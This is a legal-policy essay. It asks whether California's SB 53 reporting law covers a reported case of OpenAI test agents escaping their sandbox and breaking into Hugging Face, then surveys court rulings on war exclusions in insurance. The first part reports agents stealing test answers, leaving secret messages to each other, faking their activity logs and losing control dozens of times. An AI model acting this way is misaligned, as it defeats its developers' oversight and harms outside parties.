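They saw two ways to read the agents' conduct. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating the developer. But the agents may simply have used every available means to finish the task. In July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

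Later evidence makes deception more likely. In late August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Pho in the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Using every available means might explain why the agents stole an answer, but it does not easily explain why they faked logs, which developers rely on to see what their agents have done.

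The evaluation clause has been read in two incompatible ways. *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an article from the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, states that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, which would exempt whatever a model does during a safety test. Arnold and Llerena read the clause more narrowly, as exempting an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking on set tasks in a closed environment. To Arnold and Llerena's knowledge, nobody designed it to elicit an attack on a real company.

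Arnold and Llerena have the better reading. The words "this behavior" would be redundant if any safety test qualified for the exemption. SB 53 also requires each incident report to state whether the event involved internal use of a frontier model, so the legislature expected reports about models inside the laboratory. The narrow exemption makes practical sense too, because a developer that tries to provoke deception and succeeds has only got the result it was testing for. KQED's reading would exempt many of the events the category could cover, since testing is one of the main ways developers discover dangerous behaviour in unreleased models.

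Even under the narrow reading, OpenAI could argue that it designed the test to see whether its models could defeat security controls, that the test environment was itself a security control, and that the agents therefore did what the test was meant to elicit, but to the wrong target. This argument would be much harder to make about the faked logs.

Arnold and Llerena thought that "materially increased catastrophic risk" would be the hardest condition to meet. They point out that most improvements in a model's capabilities raise the potential consequences of its actions, and that an event with no injuries and little monetary harm is far from mass casualties. One could reasonably reply that the condition concerns what an event demonstrates rather than how much damage it does. This event showed that hundreds of agents could attack an outside company for days without their developer stopping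 them. But SB 53 does not specify a baseline for "increased". If the comparison is with what the developer already believed, a company that knew its models were dangerous could say that the attack taught it nothing new, so the best-informed developers would have the weakest duty to report.

A developer also has only 15 days to judge all this. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, so the deadline would have expired by 5 August, about three weeks before METR's findings about the logs came out. OpenAI could have searched its own logs sooner, but the state could not. Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the category is that reporting laws exist to produce this kind of information, whereas SB 53 requires no report until somebody already has it.

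### The state's position

The State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the break-in on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that it "did not meet the threshold". The word "threshold" suggests that Snow meant harm or risk rather than the evaluation clause. But it does not identify which condition was missing, so it gives developers little help in judging whether the next event is reportable.

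A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible, since the office would gain little from reports on incidents like stolen laptops. But the critics were not asking for every incident to be reportable. In this case the AI company's own models carried out the attack, and a definition could easily make that a criterion for reporting.

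Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, told the hearing that it is "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also called it "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed. By her account, lawmakers knew this at the time.

Governor Gavin Newsom's office replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires an annual review by the Department of Technology, with the first due by 1 January 2027. But the review covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who must report, and not the definition of a critical safety incident.

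Cal OES has one other source of information about unreleased models. Large developers must send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A summary might mention an escape, but this rule only requires developers to summarize their assessments, not to report events.

### Whether the vetoed bill would have covered it

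State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and its predecessor, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Wiener, who was running for Congress at the time, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in because it had "multiple state pathways" to trigger it. In July, he had told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong.

He is mostly right about the text. The version of SB 1047 that the legislature passed would have required developers to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. An event qualified if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways, and New York's legislature used almost the same list in its original RAISE Act. Two of the four fit the break-in: a model acting autonomously without a user's request, and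 a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. SB 1047 did not require injury or deception, and it had no exemption for evaluations.

The break-in would probably have been reportable under SB 1047, but OpenAI could have argued that accessing five datasets did not demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain attacks or crimes, or something of comparable gravity. OpenAI could make a similar argument under SB 53. It could also have said under SB 1047 that its staff had asked for hacking, but the failure of its controls would still have been reportable on the other ground. OpenAI would therefore have needed to win on increased risk, whereas under SB 53 it can win on any one of several conditions.

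### Two proposed repairs

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it. On 21 August 2026, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported. It wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

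The word "could" is broad enough to include failed attempts. The rest of the wording is narrow, because the conduct has to threaten both the controls and the information, and both have to belong to someone else. The wording would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but not an episode, described in the state's later complaint, in which OpenAI's agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. It also would not clearly cover the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police, because a model can send a false tip without bypassing security controls.

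OpenAI also asked for a duty to monitor (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), which is different from a duty to report. Unless the legislature also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect the conduct OpenAI describes and still not have to tell Cal OES. In the same article, an expert says the request could help OpenAI keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors.

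Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on what the government needs to learn. They would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when nobody is hurt, along with other information likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. That could include information that is unexpected, indicates advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or demonstrates a failure of safety or security. They argue that because the reports are short, the law can require more reports and save the narrow categories for more onerous disclosures. A developer in the middle of an emergency could send a simple notice and explain later.

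The word "unexpected" weakens the definition because it depends on what the developer expected. A company that has seen its agents escape dozens of times can say that the next escape is no surprise. Arnold and Llerena accept that some kinds of event will become less important to report once people understand them well. They would let an agency refine the scope by regulation, so that the developer does not decide when an event has become routine. SB 53 gives Cal OES no such power over the definition.

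The table applies each wording to the break-in and to another event that KQED describes, in which a different unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenAI disclosed that event the day before it admitted its role at Hugging Face.

| Wording | Hugging Face break-in | Escape and post to GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted | Arguably not reportable | Only if the model deceived OpenAI and the other conditions hold |
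| SB 53 without the late injury condition | Reportable as loss of control | Probably reportable |
| SB 1047 | Probably reportable | Arguable, depending on increased risk |
| OpenAI's August wording | Covered, but by a duty to monitor | Probably not covered |
| Arnold and Llerena's criteria | Reportable | Reportable as a security failure |

The legislature does not appear to have adopted either repair to the incident definition. OpenAI made its request ten days before the session ended on 31 August. The laws passed that session included AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a framework for independent AI audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Leathley's *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (2026) reports that at an oversight hearing on SB 53 on 27 October, Bauer-Kahan promised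 a comprehensive package of bills as soon as the legislature returned.

### The lawsuit

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco under laws that do not define an incident. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered the public by using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

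SB 53 does not appear in the caption, which lists the statutes the case is brought under, or in the opening paragraphs that set out the state's accusations, which refer to "loss-of-control incidents" and not to critical safety incidents. Bonta could still use SB 53 without its incident definition, because it also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so a breach of SB 53 could support a claim under that law. The state may prefer the general laws partly because they do not require it to tie OpenAI's statements to a risk of more than 50 casualties. A claim that OpenAI had failed to report the break-in would be much harder to make after Snow's testimony.

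Bonta's allegations nonetheless come close to the deception category. He accuses OpenAI of developing models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior" (lawsuit quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state's lawyers are alleging part of what SB 53 requires, three months after the state's emergency office testified that the event did not meet those requirements. The two positions are compatible because Bonta can establish a public nuisance without proving a catastrophic risk. But OpenAI could use Snow's testimony to argue that the state did not regard the danger as serious.

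The complaint also gives a figure for the incidents that SB 53 left out. According to Bonta, OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports a further allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If SB 53 had covered loss of control without injury, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report each one it discovered after the law took effect. Instead the state had to investigate, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

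The figure of 80 is a poor measure of severity, since an escape that lasted seconds might count the same as an attack that lasted days. The label is also contested. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, spoke of "misaligned model activity" and said that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the company pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, the organisations it had notified and a new framework for disclosing misalignment. Pusateri has a point about the other labs, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins of their own, and a separate case from the same month, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), names five developers as defendants.

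Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half of what SB 53 allows for a single unreported incident. A court might count violations differently. The state is also seeking restitution, the surrender of profits, and court orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models.

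## How courts read "war" and "hostile act" in insurance policies

No court has yet ruled on what counts as a critical safety incident, but judges have argued over what counts as war in insurance policies for more than 250 years. In 1766 a mob angry about the price of food burned down a malting house in Norwich, England. The owner's fire policy excluded fires caused by "any military or usurped power whatsoever", and the judges held that the mob was not such a power. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, went back to that ruling in *Pan American World Airways, Inc. v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co* (1974), when it had to classify the destruction of an airliner. Its opinion has shaped most American war-exclusion cases since.

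### Pan Am and the price of each label

On 6 September 1970, two members of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP), a small militant group, hijacked a Pan Am Boeing 747 over London. They had it flown to Beirut, where an explosives expert boarded, and then to Cairo, where the explosives destroyed it after the passengers had left. Pan Am had insured the plane for about $24 million with three sets of insurers. Its "all risk" policies covered any loss they did not exclude. Its war-risk policies from the London market covered what the all-risk policies excluded, in the same words, and the US government had insured part of the war risk too. Which insurers had to pay therefore depended on how the cause of the loss was classified.

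| Cause of the loss | Who would pay | Pan Am's recovery |
|---|---|---|
| War, insurrection or a related term, or seizure by a "military or usurped power" | London war-risk insurers $14.2 million, US government $9.8 million | $24.0 million |
| Riot or civil commotion | London war-risk insurers $14.2 million, two American all-risk groups $10.1 million | $24.3 million |
| None of these | All-risk insurers | $24.3 million |

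Every insurer denied the claim. The all-risk insurers argued that the hijacking was the act of a military or usurped power, a war, a warlike operation, a civil war, a revolution, a rebellion, an insurrection, a riot and a civil commotion. They claimed that these terms together covered every degree of violence, so any violent act had to fall under at least one of them. The war-risk insurers replied that none of the terms applied. The trial lasted 24 days, with 30 witnesses. Although the plane never flew to Jordan, much of the evidence concerned that country's politics.

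The all-risk insurers lost at trial and again on appeal. They had the burden of proof because they were relying on an exclusion. Because the Second Circuit also applied contra proferentem, they had to show that their reading of at least one term was the only reasonable one.

The insurers failed on every term. The judges held that war is fought by governments or de facto governments (bodies that act as governments), and no Arab state recognised the PFLP as one. An insurrection requires an intent to overthrow a government, and the evidence about the PFLP's aims was mixed. A riot requires a crowd, and there were only two hijackers. The judges also rejected the idea that the terms formed an unbroken scale of violence, because each term had other conditions, which left gaps between them. Relying on so many terms also suggested that the insurers weren't sure of any of them.

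The most damaging evidence against the insurers showed that they could have written a clearer exclusion. Hijackers had taken more than 200 commercial aircraft between 1960 and 1970, eight of them Pan Am's. In August 1969 the PFLP had hijacked a TWA jet and badly damaged it, and TWA's war-risk insurers, whose policy wording was similar, had refused to pay. The London market had already drafted an exclusion, AV-48, for the unlawful seizure of an aircraft in flight, and soon revised it to mention hijacking by name. One of the American groups of all-risk insurers knew the text of AV-48 by June 1969, five months before Pan Am's policies began. In May 1970 the committee that supplied the policy forms concluded that its war exclusions "do not appear to be effective" against hijackings.

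The insurers said they had left the wording general because airlines wanted cover for ordinary hijackings, and only warlike ones were supposed to go to the war-risk market. The trial judge did not believe them. The Second Circuit thought this sounded like an attempt to collect a premium for hijacking cover while excluding the hijackings that an international airline feared most.

### Holiday Inns and the limits of broad causal wording

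Holiday Inns was negotiating insurance for its foreign properties when the Pan Am decision came out. An insurance executive persuaded a reluctant underwriter to extend civil commotion cover to the company's Beirut hotel, and Holiday Inns paid an extra premium for it. The policy was issued in March 1975. Fighting between armed factions wrecked the hotel between October 1975 and April 1976.

The insurer, Aetna (a different company from the Aetna in the Pan Am case), refused to pay. Its policy excluded war, civil war, insurrection, warlike operations and several other events, and Aetna argued that the first three had caused the damage. In *Holiday Inns, Inc. v. Aetna Ins. Co.* (1983), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled that the policy covered the loss, leaving the amount for later. The judge found that the damage came from a series of civil commotions of increasing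 violence, a risk for which Holiday Inns had paid extra. There was no insurrection because the fighters were not an identifiable movement with a shared intent to take over the government, and there was no war because they were not governments.

Aetna's exclusion had broader causal wording than the Pan Am policies. Those policies excluded losses "due to or resulting from" war, and the Second Circuit took that to mean the nearest physical cause, which was two armed men over London. Aetna's clause applied to damage that an excluded event had caused "directly or indirectly, proximately or remotely". The broader wording did not help because Aetna could not prove that any excluded event had taken place. An insurer with broad causal wording can still lose if the excluded events are defined too narrowly.

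The judge also held Aetna to the Pan Am definitions because the Second Circuit had published them while the policy was being negotiated. Aetna kept the old wording, so it had little basis for claiming surprise at how the court read it.

### Universal Cable and trade meaning

In July 2014 Universal Cable Productions, part of NBCUniversal, moved filming of the television series *Dig* out of Jerusalem because Hamas was firing rockets into Israel. It sought about $7 million from its insurer, Atlantic Specialty, as Sams (2019) reported in *9th Circuit*. The policy covered the cost of escaping imminent danger, and it covered terrorism unless another exclusion applied. The exclusions included "war, including undeclared or civil war", "warlike action by a military force" of a government, sovereign "or other authority", and insurrection, rebellion or revolution.

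The opinion in the Ninth Circuit's *Universal Cable Productions, LLC v. Atlantic Specialty Insurance Company* (2019) gives a rare account of how an insurer arrived at its interpretation. Atlantic's chief underwriting officer wrote in an internal email that the claim was covered "[u]nless you are going to invoke the war exclusion", which Atlantic had never done before. Atlantic denied the claim two days after the written notice arrived, faster than the claims supervisor could remember for any other claim. In those two days its staff searched Google for news about Hamas and Israel and read one case, *Holiday Inns*, in which the insurer had lost. They did not ask the policy's underwriter what the exclusions were for, although they usually did.

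The trial judge agreed with Atlantic, reasoning that a layperson would easily call the conflict a war. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed. Under California's Civil Code, a word in a contract takes its ordinary meaning unless trade usage has given it a special one that both parties knew of or should have known of. Universal had presented court decisions, insurance treatises and an expert witness to show that insurers use "war" only for hostilities between governments, including de facto ones. Atlantic offered no evidence against this, and its own denial letter had quoted a treatise with the same definition.

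The judges held that Hamas did not qualify, because it had agreed in June 2014 to give up formal responsibility for governing and the US government had never recognised it as a sovereign. The Ninth Circuit gave the government's position great weight, but in *Spinney's v. Royal*, a separate claim over the Beirut fighting, an English judge had refused to ask the Foreign Secretary whether there was a civil war in Lebanon. He thought the question was what the words in the policy meant, and that a minister's answer about international law might only cause confusion.

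The Ninth Circuit declined to apply contra proferentem in favour of either company, because both were experienced and Universal's own broker had supplied most of the wording, copied from a standard industry form. Universal won instead because the court gave the terms their trade meaning. An article in the ABTL Report (2022) questioned why the court had preferred a technical meaning to the ordinary one. The ruling on "warlike action" is more open to challenge than the ruling on "war", because the exclusion extended to any "other authority using military personnel", and those words add little if only governments count.

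The trial judge had not addressed the exclusion for insurrection, rebellion or revolution, and the Ninth Circuit sent it back to him because it might depend on disputed facts. The parties settled on 3 March 2020, just before trial, according to Law360's page on *Universal Cable Productions LLC et al v. Atlantic Specialty Insurance Company*.

### Merck and NotPetya

The NotPetya malware spread on 27 June 2017 through an update to accounting software that companies used to file taxes in Ukraine. It scrambled data and demanded a ransom. It infected about 10,000 of the drug maker Merck's computers within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all, and Merck put its losses at $1.4 billion. By the time of the appeal, Merck and eight insurers were disputing $699,475,000, just under 40% of Merck's property cover for the year, according to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co. v. Ace Am. Ins.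 Co.* (2023).

Merck's policies excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, military forces or an agent of either. The insurers' consultant had concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia were very probably behind the NotPetya attack. The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit and relied on "hostile", which they read as covering any government act that showed ill will or a desire to harm. Merck answered that NotPetya was ransomware and not an official act of state, and that even a Russian attack would fall outside the exclusion, which concerned the use of armed force.

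Merck won at trial and on appeal. The trial judge reasoned that insurers had known for years that cyberattacks, some of them from states, were becoming more common, but had left the wording almost unchanged, so Merck could expect the exclusion to cover only traditional warfare. The appeals court held that the exclusion required military action, whoever was behind the attack. It found that courts had previously applied such exclusions only where there was a clear war or concerted military action. It also held that the plain meaning of a word in an exclusion is its narrowest meaning.

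That last step is severe, since most general words would exclude little if judges always read them as narrowly as possible. The insurers made it easier to take by arguing that "hostile" meant any act of ill will by a government, which would extend the exclusion to a foreign official who smashed a shop window out of spite. A reading limited to destructive attacks by a military unit on an enemy state would have been harder to dismiss.

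### The insurers' case against the ruling

The insurers had serious arguments, and the law firm Kennedys, which sided with them, set out several in *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, a critique of the trial ruling. The word "traditional" does not appear in the exclusion. All but one of the precedents predated the internet, and the exception, Universal Cable, involved a group that was not a state. The exclusion doesn't mention bombs, aircraft or rockets, yet nobody doubts that it covers them. At the appeal, a lawyer for an insurance trade association argued that insurers could not reasonably be expected to list every act that falls within a general exclusion, as Liberatore (2023) reported in *NotPetya Triggers War Exclusion, Insurers Tell NJ Panel*.

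The evidence that Russia was responsible for NotPetya was also unusually strong. The United States and its closest intelligence allies blamed Russia in early 2018, and in 2020 a grand jury indicted six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. The exclusion named "military, naval, or air forces" as actors and applied in peacetime as well as war. The appeals court described the attack as "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict or military objective", which is hard to reconcile with the White House's statement that NotPetya was part of a Russian effort to destabilise Ukraine.

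The court decided that the act itself must be military, and that corrupting a commercial accounting program was not a military act. During argument, the presiding judge had asked how the attack could be warlike when so much of the damage was in the United States, where Merck suffered over 80% of its losses. Four specialists in international law also told the court that the US government had been careful not to stretch the legal definition of war to fit cyberattacks. The ruling seems right about what these policyholders would have understood, but the insurers' reading of the text alone was stronger than the opinion suggests.

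The precedent is narrow. The court declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover, and the law firm Simpson Thacher thought different facts could lead to a different result (*New Jersey Appellate Court Affirms That War Exclusion Does Not Bar Coverage*, 2023).

New Jersey's highest court agreed to hear the insurers' appeal in July 2023. On 3 January 2024, just before oral argument, three of the insurers told the court that they had settled, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024). The terms are confidential, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). The food company Mondelez had sued the insurer Zurich over a NotPetya claim of about $100 million, and that case settled in 2022 before a verdict. Neither settlement helps a drafter determine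 what the words mean. An insurer with the same clause in many other policies had reason to avoid a ruling that would bind lower courts across the state, and the insurers had already lost one appeal in the Merck case.

### Where the exclusions held

Insurers have won when a government's armed forces did the damage. Alfred Vanderbilt, an American, died when a German submarine sank the British liner *Lusitania* in 1915, and his life policy excluded death due to war. In *Vanderbilt v. Travelers*, his beneficiaries argued that he was not a combatant. As the Second Circuit recounts, the New York courts held that the exclusion applied regardless of his status, because German naval forces had sunk the ship on their government's instructions during a war between Germany and Britain.

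In *New York Life v. Bennion* (1946), a federal appeals court held that the attack on Pearl Harbor was war, even though Congress did not declare war on Japan until the next day. A navy captain who died in the attack had a policy that paid extra for accidental death, but not for death from war. The Second Circuit later cited the case for the rule that a war between states needs no declaration.

Judges have disagreed about whether an undeclared conflict counts as a war. In 1953, two courts ruled on accidental-death cover for soldiers who died in the Korean conflict, which the US government called a police action. Pennsylvania's highest court ordered the insurer to pay because the conflict was not a war in the constitutional or legal sense. A New Jersey judge ruled for the insurer, holding that it was obviously a war in the ordinary sense. Policies written after that often added the words "whether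 war be declared or not".

In *International Dairy v. American Home* (1970), a parachute flare from an unidentified aircraft drifted onto a milk company's property near Saigon and started a fire. The policy excluded fire only if the direct cause was "a hostile act by or against a belligerent power". The court ruled for the insurer, even though the milk company could argue that a flare is not a weapon and that nobody meant to hit the property. It reasoned that the aircraft had dropped the flare as part of military operations, and that a flare that exposes an enemy to gunfire serves a hostile purpose. This was the Merck insurers' closest precedent on the meaning of "hostile", and the ruling depended on there being a military operation.

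The New Jersey appeals court had upheld a war exclusion in 1992, in *Diamond Shamrock v. Aetna*. The policyholder had made Agent Orange, a herbicide that US forces used in Vietnam, and wanted its insurers to cover its share of a settlement with veterans. The parties agreed that the only foreseeable use of Agent Orange was to wage war there, so the exclusion for liability "directly or indirectly" caused by war applied. The Merck insurers pointed out that this exclusion had not mentioned herbicides. But the veterans were injured by a substance made for the war they were fighting in, while Merck's losses came from malware spread through a tax program.

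An insurer can also win without proving war. In 2014 separatists in eastern Ukraine shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, and a passenger's family later sued Western Union for allegedly helping to fund them. Western Union's liability policy had almost the same three exclusions as Universal Cable's. In 2022 a New York federal court skipped "war" and "warlike action" and held that the attack arose from an insurrection, as Kennedys' *New York federal court finds War Exclusion precludes coverage for lawsuit* describes. The family's complaint alleged that the separatists wanted to break territory away from the Ukrainian government. Western Union argued that the separatists had other motives, such as intimidation and profit, but the court held that one qualifying motive was enough. Western Union appealed. The Ninth Circuit had sent the insurrection exclusion in Universal Cable's policy back to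 the trial court, so Atlantic's position in 2020 may have been better than its losses on "war" suggested.

English courts have reached similar results with other words. *Hamilton v. Afghan Global* (2024), a High Court case, concerned a warehouse that the Taliban took over in 2021. The policy excluded loss from "seizure", listed alongside confiscation, nationalisation and requisition. Under a common rule of interpretation, a word takes some of its meaning from its neighbours, so the policyholder argued that only a governing authority could carry out a seizure. The judge held that seizure also covers taking property by force, whoever does it, and that the exclusion applied. The neighbours rule can narrow a word, as it narrowed "hostile" in the Merck case because "warlike" and "military" appeared beside it, but a judge who finds the word clear on its own may give the neighbours little weight.

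### One label, two meanings

The Second Circuit has also called a terrorist attack an act of war. In *Cedar & Washington v. Port Authority* (2014), a property company sought the cost of removing contaminated dust from its building near the World Trade Center. It sued the site's owner, the airlines and others under the federal law that makes responsible parties pay for cleaning up hazardous substances. That law exempts pollution caused by an "act of war", and the court held that the September 11 attacks qualified, so the defendants did not have to pay.

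Neither al-Qaeda nor the PFLP was a government, and both had hijacked American airliners, but the "war" label served a different purpose in each case. Under the pollution law, it relieved defendants of the cost of an attack they did not control. In an insurance policy, it would have relieved an insurer of a risk it had collected a premium to cover. The trial judge warned that the ruling "should not be a precedent for cognate laws of insurance", and the Second Circuit agreed that courts should still read war exclusions in contracts narrowly. When Atlantic cited the case five years later to argue that Hamas could wage war, the Ninth Circuit declined to apply it for this reason.

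### How far the rules carry over to incident laws

The rules from these cases apply most directly to private contracts that use AI incident labels. If a developer writes "security incident" into its standard terms, a court that finds the phrase ambiguous will probably read it against the developer. But if two large companies negotiate the phrase, or the customer's broker supplies it, Universal Cable suggests that neither side should rely on that rule.

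Incident statutes differ from insurance policies in ways that mostly help a company trying to avoid the label. In the insurance cases, the insurer bore the burden of proof because it wanted to call the event a war. Under an incident law, that burden falls on the state, since it is the party seeking the label, and it may have nothing like the forensic report and public indictment that the Merck insurers could cite.

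Contra proferentem does not apply to statutes. The rule is justified in insurance because the insurer chose the words and could price the risk of losing a dispute over them. In the Pan Am case, the Second Circuit told the insurers that they should have set their premiums with the rule in mind. A legislature collects no premium and gains nothing from vagueness. Even if a company's lobbyists suggested an ambiguous phrase, no rule requires a court to read it against the company.

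Under the rule of lenity, courts can still resolve doubt against the state, though the rule is weaker where the penalties are civil. Courts also read safety laws in light of their protective purpose, so a judge applying SB 53 may accept the looser reading of "materialization", which does not require more than 50 casualties. In an ordinary civil case, the state would have to persuade the judge that its reading was the better one, whereas Pan Am's insurers had to show that theirs was the only reasonable one.

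Relying on trade meaning is riskier for AI terms than it was for "war". Universal could prove what insurers meant by "war" from decades of judicial opinions and treatises, most written by people with no stake in its claim. "Loss of control" has no comparable history. A court looking for its technical meaning would find much of the usage in documents that the developers themselves had published, and OpenAI already prefers the term "misaligned model activity". The federal agencies' October guidance on control incidents is a better source, but if the statute defined the term, the court would not need to look for its meaning elsewhere.

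The neighbours rule also applies to statutes, and here it may help the state. SB 53's categories for stolen weights and for loss of control each require only a single injury. A catastrophic-risk category that required more than 50 casualties would be out of proportion to them, which supports the looser reading of "materialization". A developer could reply that the categories have different triggers because they address different dangers. The outcome in the Afghan warehouse case suggests that neither the state nor a developer should depend on the rule.

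The argument from what the drafter could have written applies almost unchanged to AI incident laws, and it weakens the case for reading SB 53 to cover an event like the Hugging Face break-in. Lawmakers in California and New York had the wider wording of SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act available and enacted something narrower. A judge could treat that choice as the Second Circuit treated AV-48, as proof that the drafters knew how to cover the event. The inference is stronger for California, where the injury condition was a late amendment, than for a legislature that copied another state's text.

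It is less clear what a court should infer when a legislature leaves a failed definition unchanged. The trial judge in the Merck case held the insurers' inaction against them, but insurers can change their forms at renewal, while a bill can fail for reasons unrelated to its wording. Judges are usually cautious about reading meaning into a bill that did not pass.

The September 11 cases also bear on private contracts that borrow statutory terms. If a policy excludes losses from a "critical safety incident" without defining the term, the insurer might cite the definition in SB 53. The policyholder could answer that California wrote that definition to decide which incidents the state needs to know about, so it is weak evidence of which losses the parties meant to leave uninsured. An insurer that wants the statutory meaning has to incorporate the statute by name, and it should state whether a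 regulator's view that an event "did not meet the threshold" is also binding under the policy.

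## How insurers rewrote their exclusions, and what AI policies now say

London's aviation insurers had begun replacing their general war exclusion before Pan Am lost its 747, and they kept refining the new wording afterwards. One version, AVN 48B, was still in use when Russia invaded Ukraine. AXA's *War, Hi-Jacking and other Perils Exclusion Clause AVN 48B* (2003) reproduces its seven paragraphs. One paragraph keeps the traditional list, from "war" and "invasion" to "usurped power". The others exclude nuclear weapons, strikes and riots, political or terrorist acts, malicious acts and sabotage, seizure or detention by a government, and hijacking.

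### Naming the act

The drafters stopped relying on "war" to cover new kinds of violence and described the acts instead. This removed most of the issues on which Pan Am's all-risk insurers lost. An insurer using AVN 48B doesn't have to prove that a militant group is a government, because the paragraph on political acts applies to anyone, "whether or not agents of a sovereign Power". It also doesn't have to prove that enough people took part to make a riot, or that the hijackers meant to overthrow a government. The hijacking paragraph does not mention motive, so it covers a passenger who wants to get to Cuba as well as a guerrilla. The Second Circuit thought that any of three such paragraphs in an earlier version, AV-48A, might well have excluded Pan Am's loss.

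An exclusion that describes an act can be too narrow. AVN 48B limits hijacking to people "on board" who take control of an aircraft in flight. This would not cover a hacker who took over the controls from the ground, though the insurer could still use the paragraph about malicious acts. If an AI agent took over the controls while pursuing a badly specified task, the loss would be even harder to exclude. The agent isn't a person, and the aircraft's owner could argue, as Hugging Face's chief executive said of OpenAI's agents, that there was no malicious intent. The ordinary policy might then have to pay.

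The drafters also fixed when a hijacking ends. AVN 48B excludes claims that arise while the aircraft is outside the owner's control because of a listed peril. Control returns only when the plane is safely back at a suitable airfield, parked, with its engines off and nobody under duress. The judgment in *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025) records that the policy of AerCap, an aircraft leasing company, also defines "in flight" by when the external doors close and open. Investigators can check facts like these afterwards. SB 53 has no similar test for when a loss of control ends, so it gives no way to tell one long escape from several short ones.

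Even when an exclusion names an act clearly, people can dispute which losses it covers. In October 1990 a hijacked Boeing 737 landed at Guangzhou and hit a parked Boeing 707 and Boeing 757, destroying all three planes. *Aviation insurance*, in Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter, recorded the case as one about the meaning of the standard hijacking exclusion. The 737 was plainly hijacked, but it is less obvious that the parked planes, which no hijacker boarded, were lost to a hijacking.

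AVN 48B was tested on much larger losses after February 2022, when Western companies could not recover aircraft they had leased to Russian airlines. Like Pan Am, the lessors had matching all-risks and war-risks covers, but here the list of perils in AVN 48B divided the two. According to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025), the claims tried in London concerned 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines with an insured value of more than $4.5 billion, and the trial lasted five months and involved over 50 barristers.

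The two groups of insurers disagreed mainly about what caused the loss. The all-risks insurers blamed an act or order of the Russian government, which would make it a war risk, while the war-risks insurers blamed the airlines' commercial decision to keep the planes. Mr Justice Butcher held that the owners lost the planes on 10 March 2022, when Russia banned their export. The ban counted as a "restraint" or "detention" by a government, as Stewarts' *War and Political Risk* (2026) explains, so the war-risks insurers had to pay. According to 7KBW's *War risks insurers permission to appeal in AerCap Ireland Ltd v AIG*, three of them got permission to appeal in March 2026, partly on whether there had been a total loss.

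The specific wording let the judge match the export ban to particular words in the list. It did not prevent the dispute, because the two covers came from different insurers and could pay different amounts. AerCap, which claimed for 116 aircraft, argued first for the all-risks cover because its war-risks section had a limit of $1.2 billion. But since the war-risks section covered the same causes of loss that the all-risks section excluded, the owners could claim under both in the alternative, with no gap between them.

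### Lloyd's and state-backed cyberattacks

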